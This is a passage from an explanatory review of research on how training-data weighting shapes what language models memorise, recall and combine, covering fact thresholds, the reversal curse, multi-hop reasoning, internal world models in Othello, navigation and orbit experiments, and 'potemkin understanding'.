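A larger model has already stored the most useful web patterns, so it loses less by making room for biographies. If s(M) were 1 instead of 4, the threshold would fall to a weight of about 0.09. Gu and colleagues found that the threshold falls as a power law as models grow. The threshold also depends on p, how often each biography appears in training, so the thresholds for their 70-million and 410-million models are comparable only if p is the same for both.

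The theory describes an ideal learner, which real training only approximates, and it assumes that all the invented facts are equally common.

### What this means for a lightly weighted discipline

A corpus that gives chemistry little weight can still produce a model that knows some chemistry. When r is small, the left side of the condition is roughly r times p, which is the frequency of a fact in the corpus as a whole. The theory therefore applies to individual facts more than to disciplines. Cookery and hiking sites mention that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, so a model can learn this even if its corpus contains few chemistry papers. The melting point of an obscure compound may appear in only two papers, so a model is less likely to learn it when chemistry has little weight.

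Extra weight also doesn't help every fact equally. Doubling the weight of chemistry helps with facts of intermediate frequency, since the common ones were already above the threshold and the most obscure may still be below it. Because facts in a real discipline vary so much in frequency, a model's knowledge of it should improve gradually as its weight rises, without the sudden jump that Gu and colleagues saw with equally common facts.

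The weights in these experiments can't be used to estimate how much chemistry a commercial model needs. The largest models have hundreds of times as many parameters as the largest one trained in the experiments, so their thresholds should be far lower.

Gu and colleagues propose two remedies for a source that has to keep a low weight. The first is to train on a random part of it. In the example above, at a weight of 0.2, dropping half the biographies would double how often each of the others came up. The benefit of storing a bit would rise from 2.5 to 5, and the learner would store all the remaining biographies, which is more than it would store from the full set. The second remedy is to add compact restatements of the facts, so that each fact takes fewer tokens and comes up more often in the same amount of text.

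### Why trial runs can mislead

Poolside and the Olmo team use small trial models to choose weights, but thresholds make this risky. Suppose a developer tests biographies at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 on the smaller model from the example. The model would learn none of them at either weight, so including them would seem to waste tokens. The larger model, whose threshold is 0.09, would learn from them at both weights. Gu and colleagues warn that a good mix for a large model may be a bad one for a small model, and vice versa.

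A trial can also mislead by being too short, even if the model is the right size. If a 100-million-token encyclopedia has a weight of 0.1, a full run of 8 billion tokens covers it eight times, but a trial one-sixteenth as long covers only half of it. Any harm from repetition can't show up in the trial, so a weight chosen from the trial tends to be too high.

*Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured this error. The researchers mixed web pages with WikiText, a set of highly rated Wikipedia articles, and looked for the mix that trained models to predict unseen WikiText best. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a trial with a sixteenth of the tokens missed the best weight by 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also cut WikiText to a sixteenth, so that the trial repeated it as often as the full run would, the error fell to 0.10.

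The correction isn't always helpful or necessary. For a 30-million-parameter model, it worsened the prediction from a single short trial. Developers can also get close to the best weight by running several ordinary trials of increasing length and extrapolating, but in this experiment those trials used 19% to 94% as many tokens as the full run.

### How much weight is enough

A weight can also be too high if it makes the model repeat the same documents too often. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports an experiment in which MusicPile, a collection of text about music, made up between 0% and 10% of the pretraining mix. In runs of under 30 billion tokens, a 10% share gave the lowest loss on unseen music text. By about 50 billion tokens, the model with a 10% share was getting worse because it was overfitting, which means learning the particular documents at the expense of music text in general.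 At 200 billion tokens, the best share was between 2% and 5%. Some music text was better than none at every length of training.

This doesn't conflict with the threshold that Gu and colleagues found, because the two experiments measure different things. A model can get better at reproducing a document's facts while getting worse at predicting other documents on the same subject. For a small discipline, though, a weight high enough for the model to learn the rarer facts may be close to one that makes it overfit.

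A narrow subject can have a much larger share of midtraining. In *Everything in Moderation*, Xu and Zheng (2026) tested how large that share should be, using five kinds of logic puzzle in place of academic disciplines: ciphers, invented mathematical operations, formal logic, constraint puzzles and reasoning from counterfactual premises. They midtrained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 1.5 billion tokens, in 30 mixes, and repeated each run five times.

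Performance on each of the five kinds of puzzle was best when that kind made up a moderate share of the training mix, from an estimated 9.9% for ciphers to 35.1% for constraint puzzles. These best shares add up to 102%, so no mix could provide them all. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of any single share, because raising one always lowers another.

Accuracy on a subject can fall sharply when midtraining leaves that subject out, but much of the drop may come from further training on other material of any kind, which can disrupt skills that a model already has. In one mix with no counterfactual puzzles, accuracy on them fell from 83.6% before midtraining to 45.6% afterwards. When Xu and Zheng replaced all five kinds of puzzle with educational web pages, it fell further, to 29.2%.

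Post-training repaired much of this. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the model that had seen no counterfactual puzzles in midtraining scored 88.8% on them, slightly better than a model that had skipped midtraining. Its average over all five kinds was 65.9%, against 66.1% for a model midtrained on equal shares. Differences between subjects were harder to reduce. Xu and Zheng fine-tuned 24 of the models with extra examples of their weakest subjects, which raised accuracy by an average of 4.3 percentage points. They compared every pair of subjects within each model, and none of the 240 gaps shrank by 5 points or more. Large changes were unlikely with so little fine-tuning, and more might have closed some gaps. The puzzles also test reasoning with rules stated in the question, so the best shares for learning the facts of chemistry or law could be quite different.

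### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

For well-documented facts, the largest models seem to have passed the thresholds already. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It distinguishes two causes of wrong answers: encoding failures, where the model never stored the fact, and recall failures, where the model stored it but can't retrieve it.

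To test encoding, the researchers gave the model the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as encoded if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test knowledge, they removed the passage and asked four questions. Two were direct, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as known only if the model was right more than half the time on all four. They collected eight answers to every question, both with and without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

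Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without thinking and 11% to 12% with thinking. Among Google's smaller Gemma 3 models, the 1-billion-parameter version failed to encode 85% of the facts and the 27-billion-parameter version failed to encode 23%. As these models grew, recall failures made up a larger share of the remaining errors.

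Rare facts were the hardest to recall. The researchers roughly estimated how common a fact was from visits to its Wikipedia page. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the rare ones. So a fact that comes up just often enough for a model to store it may still be hard to retrieve.

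Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 answered direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and reversed questions for 74%. The disadvantage disappeared when the models chose from four possible answers. They had evidently stored the link between the band and the club in both directions, but often couldn't name the band when given only the club. Rewording a question in the same direction made no significant difference.

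Thinking helped most where recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 percentage points and of popular ones by 11. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered between 40% and 65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with under 20% of those they hadn't encoded. The researchers conclude that thinking mainly helps a model find what it has stored. For example, a model might recall the name of the club by first writing down what it knows about the band's early years in Manchester. They acknowledge that some of the improvement could come from models working out missing facts from related ones.

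Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it passes all four. Stricter scoring can't explain the whole gap, though, because GPT-5 failed direct questions about 17% of the facts it had encoded.

The more serious limit is the choice of Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training data and other websites often repeat. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on more obscure facts. The 1,400 questions span seven levels of difficulty, from common knowledge to the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of little-cited computer scientists. Li compared 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, and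 size explained 91% of the variation between models. Even the largest couldn't reliably name a researcher's field and one of their works if the researcher had 10 to 50 citations.

Newer models recalled facts no better than older ones of the same size, although reasoning per parameter has improved quickly. Li's explanation is that a model can apply a general method to many problems but has to store each arbitrary fact, such as a founding year, separately.

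Li's questions test encoding and recall together, so the models may have stored some of the answers they failed to give. They probably hadn't stored them all, because larger models did much better. Giving Wikipedia more weight would therefore add little to what the largest models store, though it might make its rarer facts easier to recall. For a discipline whose findings appear only in a few specialised papers, the weight of those papers and the size of the model probably still limit what the model stores.

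## How separate facts become connected knowledge

A model may store two facts and still be unable to combine them. Pretraining lowers the loss on each passage separately, so a model can learn that the moon raises the tides and that the moon is moving away from the Earth without linking the two. Whether the model can conclude that the tides are weakening depends on how it stored the two facts and whether it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

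### Facts that work in one direction

The simplest inference is to reverse a fact. Anyone who knows that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also name the first woman in space. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often couldn't do this. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities, then gave it the descriptions and asked for the names. When the training sentences had put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When they had put the name first, the model never gave the right name, and it assigned that name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither did models trained on 30 paraphrases of each fact in the same order.

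This happens because a model predicts each token from the ones before it. Training on a sentence that starts with Hawthorne's name makes the model more likely to produce the title after the name, but doesn't require it to produce the name from the title. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash and found a further obstacle. Some of the training sentences ended with a celebrity's name, and the fine-tuned model preferred those names whatever the question.

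The models can do the logic needed to reverse a sentence. When Lampinen and colleagues put all the training sentences in the prompt instead of training the model on them, it reversed them almost perfectly. But a model shouldn't reverse every sentence, since "all dogs are mammals" doesn't imply that all mammals are dogs. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines success as giving the inverse relation, such as "child of" for "parent of".

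Several changes to training reduce the reversal curse. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact. Another approach trains the model to fill gaps using the words on both sides. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained this way, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) shows that ordinary next-token training can also work if developers add suitable text to the training data.

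Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents and write what followed from them, including reversals, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning text. This raised accuracy on reversed questions from near zero to nearly the level the model reached with the documents in its prompt. They also found that a model could reverse some facts without the added inferences if the facts belonged to a larger structure. A model that has read that birds include eagles may also have read that eagles have wings, which gives it another way to infer that eagles are birds.

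These repairs may not give the model a single fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined the internal representations of models that had learned to reverse facts by filling in gaps, and found evidence suggesting that the models stored the two directions separately. Training helped only when it required the model to predict the name itself. If a concept joins different descriptions of one thing, as Beckmann and Queloz hold, answering in both directions is weaker evidence of having the concept than it seems.

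The gap between forward and reversed questions has narrowed in commercial models. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about 1,000 celebrities and their parents. It named a parent correctly 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the child only 33% of the time. On the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions shrank from 9 percentage points to 2 when it could think first. These tests differ too much to measure progress precisely. Success on multiple-choice versions doesn't prove that the models had stored the reversed facts, because a model given Oasis as an option can start from the band and check whether it is linked to the Boardwalk club.

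Popular facts appear in both orders somewhere in a large corpus. But Golovneva and colleagues point out that most facts are rare, so the problem persists even with trillions of tokens. The problem should therefore be worst in disciplines with little text.

### Why varied phrasing makes a fact usable

A model can also fail on a question asked in the trained direction if its training data states the fact in only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with 100,000 of their invented people. Models trained on one biography per person correctly answered only 9.7% of questions about people not covered in fine-tuning. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6% correctly.

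In a single fixed biography, a person's field of study always follows the same birthday, home town and university, so the model can use all of those words as its cue. But a question supplies only the name. When the order of the other details varies, the name is the only cue that always comes first, and the model learns to attach the facts to it. Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by using simple decoders to read facts from a model's internal representations. In models trained on varied biographies, the decoders could read almost all of a person's details from the representation of the name, whereas in models trained on fixed biographies, the details were spread over the other words of the text.

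When the researchers rewrote the biographies of only some people, accuracy also rose considerably for people whose biographies they had left unchanged. The models had apparently learned a general tendency to attach facts to names.

Fine-tuning on questions couldn't fix facts that a model had stored badly, however large the model or long the training. Mixing the questions into pretraining did work, reaching 86.6% accuracy with a single biography per person. Developers who add questions and answers to midtraining, as the Olmo team did, may be getting some of this benefit. Facts from a discipline with many competing textbooks already appear in varied wording, but a result that appears in only one specialised paper does not.

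### Two steps inside the model

Combining two facts is harder than retrieving one. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. A model that answers immediately has to identify Lennon without writing his name first.

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for the missing name inside Llama and Pythia models. They copied the list of numbers a layer produced for one word into a different prompt, which asked the model to describe what the numbers represented. If the model wrote about John Lennon, the numbers from that layer already represented the song's performer.

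They found a sequence that explains how a model can reach the answer:

1. Early layers revise the numbers for "Imagine" until they represent Lennon.
2. Middle layers pass this information to the last word of the prompt.
3. Later layers use it to look up Lennon's wife, and the model writes "Yoko Ono".

In a Llama model with 40 layers, the intermediate name first became readable at about layer 8 on average, and the final answer at about layer 17. Researchers could read the intermediate name in only 41% to 78% of cases, so the model may also reach answers in other ways. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether the steps in longer chains follow the order of the layers.

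A model could also answer without identifying Lennon, because his songs and the name Yoko Ono often appear together. Biran and colleagues therefore removed questions that the model could answer from a fragment such as "The spouse of Imagine is".

The sequence suggests why models fail even when they have learned both facts. Each layer runs once, in order, so if the model identifies Lennon too late, the layers that store the fact about his wife may already have run. To test this, Biran and colleagues took numbers from a later layer, put them into an earlier one and ran the model from there. This could correct up to 66% of the failures. That figure is a maximum because they tried many pairs of layers and counted a failure as correctable if any pair worked.

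Larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that the first step improved as models grew but the second did not.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on made-up facts, together with two-step questions that used only some of them. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had already served as the second step in other training questions. Its accuracy stayed near chance, no matter how long it trained, if it had read the second fact only on its own.

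Besides reading that Ono was Lennon's wife, the model needs practice at using that fact after working out Lennon's name from something else, as in a question about the spouse of the singer of "Jealous Guy". When the fact appears on its own, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers pass it on. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the answer, which they have never learned to do for this fact.

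Zhang and colleagues fixed this by running the same set of layers twice. The second pass had access to everything the first had stored, and the model could answer all the kinds of two-step question it had failed before. Most commercial developers don't disclose their models' designs in enough detail to tell whether the models do anything similar.

### Writing out the steps

A model can get much the same benefit by writing down the intermediate name. Once "John Lennon" is in the text, the model can read it like any other words and use all its layers to work on the second question.

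Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether language models can combine facts learned separately. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training text also included worked examples of two-step questions about other couples. The models could usually say where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out their reasoning, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer at once, even though they recalled each fact perfectly.

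Forcing the model to store the first fact in lower layers than the second didn't help. Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch, in which training on the first fact teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer, but the second step needs a representation of Hay that the model can use to look up the second fact. This fits Zhang and colleagues' later explanation.

Two changes made immediate answers possible. One was putting both facts in the same document, though the model may then have learned to link Russ directly to Showing rather than through Hay. The other was replacing the second invented fact with a real one from pretraining. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, a Llama model could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language. It immediately answered about 20% of such questions correctly, compared with about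 65% of questions about the real facts alone. No document could have linked the fictional person to Scala's creator, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

The contrast arises partly because fine-tuning trains a model on a few invented facts in a short time, while pretraining gives it many more chances to use a fact in combination with others. But the results suggest that a model learns connections between facts best when its training texts already state them. When they don't, a model that reasons in writing can often make the connections itself, if it recalls the relevant facts.

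### Inferring what no document states

In some experiments, models combine scattered evidence without writing out their reasoning. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that each gave partial evidence about an unstated fact. In one task, the examples gave distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. No single distance was enough to locate the city, but after training the model could say it was Paris and answer other questions about it. Fine-tuning worked on five kinds of task, sometimes when giving the model the same examples in a prompt had failed. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

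This seems to conflict with the failure to find where Russ's spouse was born. A likely explanation is that only one of the two inferences reduces the loss. Training favours representing the unknown city as Paris because this helps the model predict all the distances, while linking Russ to Showing doesn't help it predict any sentence in the training text.

Models can also turn a description into behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model learned from its training text that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When the researchers prompted it to act as Pangolin, it replied in German. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which the training text confirmed the claims of some sources and contradicted those of others. Models absorbed more from the reliable sources. A source's influence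 can therefore depend on how well it agrees with the rest of the corpus, as well as on its weight.

The same ability produces false conclusions. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five models and found that they learned associations quickly whether or not one thing caused the other. Suppose the training text describes several people who live in France and speak French. If the model then learns that someone else lives in France, it will reasonably infer that this person speaks French. But if the people in the text all happen to program in Java, it may just as readily infer that this person does too. Connecting facts is valuable only if the model can tell which connections to trust, and a narrow set of examples gives it little basis for judging that.

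### Tracing answers back to documents

Researchers can also study connections by asking which documents contributed to an answer. Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if a training document had more or less weight. They studied two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of five million pretraining documents.

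For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the influential documents rarely contained the answer. Many showed how to solve that kind of problem, in a formula or code, and the same documents tended to influence many problems of the same kind. This is evidence that the models had learned methods they could apply to new numbers. The evidence covers only a few simple kinds of mathematics, and the sample was a small part of the corpus, so it could have missed other influential documents.

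A model trained on "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. Berglund and colleagues cite Grosse and colleagues (2023), who used influence functions to show that the curse affects facts learned in pretraining as well as in fine-tuning.

### What code and mathematics add, and what they cost

Code and mathematics could be more useful as training data than their subject matter suggests if a page that demonstrates a method helps with many problems, while a page that states a fact helps mainly with that fact. Aryabumi and colleagues tested this in *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024) by training models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on different mixes of text and code. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and general knowledge by up to 4.2%, compared with training on text alone. Reasoning was best when code made up about a quarter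 of the mix. Larger shares reduced general knowledge, and a model trained only on code knew very little.

The loss of knowledge is unsurprising, because code rarely mentions who composed a song or when a treaty was signed, and it replaces text that does. Poolside's gains in programming and mathematics came with a similar loss on tests of common sense.

Mathematical training after pretraining has less consistent effects, which depend partly on the training method. Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and found that most that had become good at mathematics had improved little in other fields. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Imitating worked solutions often damaged its other abilities, while reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, let the improvement spread to other subjects.

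### Having the facts and using them

Some questions test connections across a whole field. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) introduces 4,800 multiple-choice questions that each depend on a complete list, such as the 88 official constellations. A model might have to sort the constellations into groups, count each group and compare the totals. The researchers also asked models to write out the lists.

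The 11 open models tested did badly at both tasks. Their lists scored between 5 and 37 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items. The models answered between 16% and 44% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 10% to 12.5%. More surprisingly, they were no more likely to answer a question correctly when they could produce more of the list behind it (the correlation was 0.002). Qwen3.5-27B had the best score on the questions but one of the worst on the lists.

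To find out what was missing, the researchers varied the help they gave. These are the average scores:

| Help given | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| The complete list | 33.9% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 34.1% |
| Both | 46.8% |

The list and step-by-step reasoning each raised scores by about 2 points alone, but together they raised scores by 15 points. The models made little use of the list unless they worked through it, and reasoning helped little when items were missing. Even with both, the models answered more than half the questions incorrectly.

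Stronger models do better but make the same kinds of mistake. Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning step by step without the list, answered 65% of the questions correctly. In a sample of 100 errors, the researchers attributed 42 to missing knowledge, 38 to misapplied knowledge and 17 to failing to recognise what the question required.

*The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) studied the same gap with patents. The researchers chose pairs of patents with very similar wording that patent examiners had confirmed describe different inventions. Llama 3.1 8B judged about 70% of the pairs to be the same invention. The researchers then had it write questions about each patent, such as what a component does, and answer them from memory before judging again. Its errors fell substantially. Answers based on scientific papers reduced them further,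 but by a smaller amount. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed but had failed to use it.

The design of the main test weakens this conclusion. Every pair in it consisted of different inventions, so anything that made the model say "different" more often would count as better understanding. Small models were prone to such biases. Mistral 7B, for example, tended to answer yes both when asked whether two patents were the same and when asked whether they were different. Much larger Llama models already did well without the extra questions, which suggests that larger models have less trouble using what they know, at least when both texts are in the prompt.

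## Whether models learn the rules behind what they can predict and explain

A harbour master can predict tomorrow's high tide from old tide tables without knowing that the moon affects the tides. The predictions will be good for that harbour, but the tables would be no help on a planet with two moons. Language models are also trained to predict, so an accurate model may have learned the rules that produce its data, or only patterns that happen to hold in that data. Explanations raise the same doubt, because a model that can define a concept may have learned only the definition.

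### A board inside a model

A language model has an internal model of a domain if its internal activity records the state of that domain and its output depends on that record. Researchers test these two conditions separately.

To look for the record, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that estimates the state of the domain from the numbers produced by one of the model's layers. If the probe is right about new examples, the numbers contain that information. The model may still not use it, so researchers also change the numbers to represent a different state and check whether the model's output changes to match.

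The best-known experiment of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations* (2023), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of the squares that players had chosen. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, yet nearly all the moves it suggested were legal.

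Researchers used probes to read what was on each square from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change the colour of a disc, the model began to suggest moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have led to that position. It can't have memorised how games continue from impossible positions, so it was evidently choosing moves using something like an internal board.

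How fully the model represents the board is less clear. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello models would use the board for anything besides choosing moves. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, then created 100 tasks, each of which gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1. For each task, they fine-tuned the network on 100 labelled examples and had it label other games. Players can often reach the same position by making the same moves in a different order. A network that represents a game by its position should give the same label to games that reach the same position, and should often give different labels to games that reach different ones.

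A transformer (the kind of network that GPT models use) trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for separating different ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The same network without any Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Although 99.9% of the trained network's top suggestions were legal, learning to predict moves had not made it more likely to rely on the board.

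Random labels make this a harsh test, and training on moves helped with more natural questions. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network. They also fine-tuned models to write out the whole board. These boards often contained mistakes, but frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. The models seem to track just enough of the board to find a legal move. This is compatible with the earlier experiment, which measured the altered board's effect on moves.

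### Good directions from an incoherent map

An earlier study of taxi directions had found a similar gap. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from slightly imperfect versions of these, and some from random routes. The models gave good directions, but this did not show that they had learned the street map.

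The researchers tested this with pairs of routes. Two taxis with the same destination can reach the same corner by different streets, and from there the same turns are open to both. A model with a coherent map should therefore accept the same continuations for both taxis. The researchers counted a continuation as accepted if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. By this measure, all the models often accepted a continuation for one taxi but not for the other.

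A second test checked whether models could tell different situations apart. The models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes did poorly, while the one trained on random wandering did well, probably because efficient routes use few of the possible turns and so contain little information about the rest of the city. A corpus of only expert performances could have the same weakness in other subjects.

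Even the model trained on random wandering lacked a coherent map. When the researchers reconstructed a street plan from its routes, the plan included streets that don't exist. To distinguish a wrong map from occasional errors, they also reconstructed a plan from correct routes with random errors added.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. This was enough to predict where a planet would be, but it didn't explain why. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation did, and it also covered falling objects and the tides. It gives the force between two bodies as

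F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a transformer that could predict planets' orbits, as Kepler did, would also learn the laws Newton used to explain them. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its squared error in predicting a planet's position one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed the planet hadn't moved.

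They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions in our own solar system. The predictions were poor. In a larger test on thousands of simulated systems, they applied symbolic regression to the model's predictions. This method searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass but not on distance. When the researchers instead gave a very simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

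A light planet follows the same path around the sun as one twice as heavy, so its path doesn't reveal the total force on it. The model may therefore have had no way to learn the masses, so the researchers gave it two true forces from each system they tested it on. Because the masses within a system stay the same, the model then only had to account for distance. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly pull on each other. Its predictions implied a force that falls exponentially with distance, which is also wrong.

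Large language models also did badly, even though Newton's law appears many times in their training data. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet with the force filled in at 10 of 450 positions, and most of the models' predictions for the other positions were poor. The prompt didn't label the numbers as forces, so they had to recognise the law from its effects. The test was small, covering five solar systems.

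Accurate prediction can't guarantee that a model has found the law, even in principle. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) gives the example of an object on a circular orbit. Its path could come from a pull that weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does, or from one that grows in proportion to the distance, as a spring's does. If the two pulls are equal at that radius, the paths are identical, and watching the orbit for longer won't show which law applies. An experimenter could find out by releasing the object from rest at twice the radius, where the pull would be a quarter as strong as on the orbit under the first law and twice as strong under the second.

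The simulated solar systems mostly don't have this problem, because planets on elongated orbits pass through many distances. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause in the model's design instead. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each a separate token. A transformer starts training without any information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained model, its internal numbers accounted for only 86% of the variation in position, and the points of a circular orbit had blurred into four clouds. Newton's law depends on distance, which a model can't calculate accurately from such imprecise positions.

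Using far fewer bins helped a lot. Replacing the tokens with coordinates also gave the model accurate positions, but small errors built up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers solved this by adding random noise to the positions during training, so that the model learned to predict from imperfect inputs.

The improved model predicted orbits well but still relied on ellipses more than forces. It switched to forces when the researchers cut the number of positions it could see from 100 to 2. The arithmetic of motion suggests why. Over a short time step Δt,

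next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²,

where a is the planet's acceleration, which equals the force divided by its mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model that sees only two positions has to work out a from where the planet is. One that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

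The probes showed this difference. The table gives the fraction of the variation in each quantity that they could recover.

| Quantity | Model sees 2 positions | Model sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the planet | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models that saw more positions were also more accurate, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for prediction therefore favoured Kepler's description, and the researchers obtained Newton's by limiting the model to two positions, which they knew in advance was the right number. Every sun in their simulations had the same mass, so the model didn't have to learn how the force depends on mass. They present the result as evidence that a model needs suitable constraints to find a law, and the experiments support that, at least for orbits.

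A chatbot's training data already contains Newton's law, so changing physical laws is a better test of whether it can work with them. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the physics of invented worlds. The models had to infer regularities, formulate them and organise the results. They passed 6 of 15 trials, with Claude passing three of its five, GPT two and Gemini one. Different models failed at different steps. Five trials each are too few to rank the models, but all three could do the task at least some of the time.

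### Defining a concept and using it

Language models usually encounter rules as verbal definitions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme. It correctly said that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked it to fill in the missing last word of the third line. It chose "soft". When they asked separately whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

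The researchers argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call the pattern potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were only façades. The pattern matters because developers often test models on exams written for people. Examiners can't cover every use of a concept, so they ask a few questions that people can answer only if they understand it. Mancoridis and colleagues call such questions a keystone set. These questions work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

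To state this more precisely, let an interpretation f of a concept be a rule that sorts every relevant statement or example into valid and invalid, and let f* be the correct interpretation. Let H be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of questions for which

if f is in H and f = f* on S, then f = f* everywhere.

The condition doesn't cover interpretations outside H. If a model can misunderstand a concept in a way that no person would, it can answer every question in S correctly and still misapply the concept elsewhere. Correct answers on S are then weaker evidence of understanding for a model than for a person.

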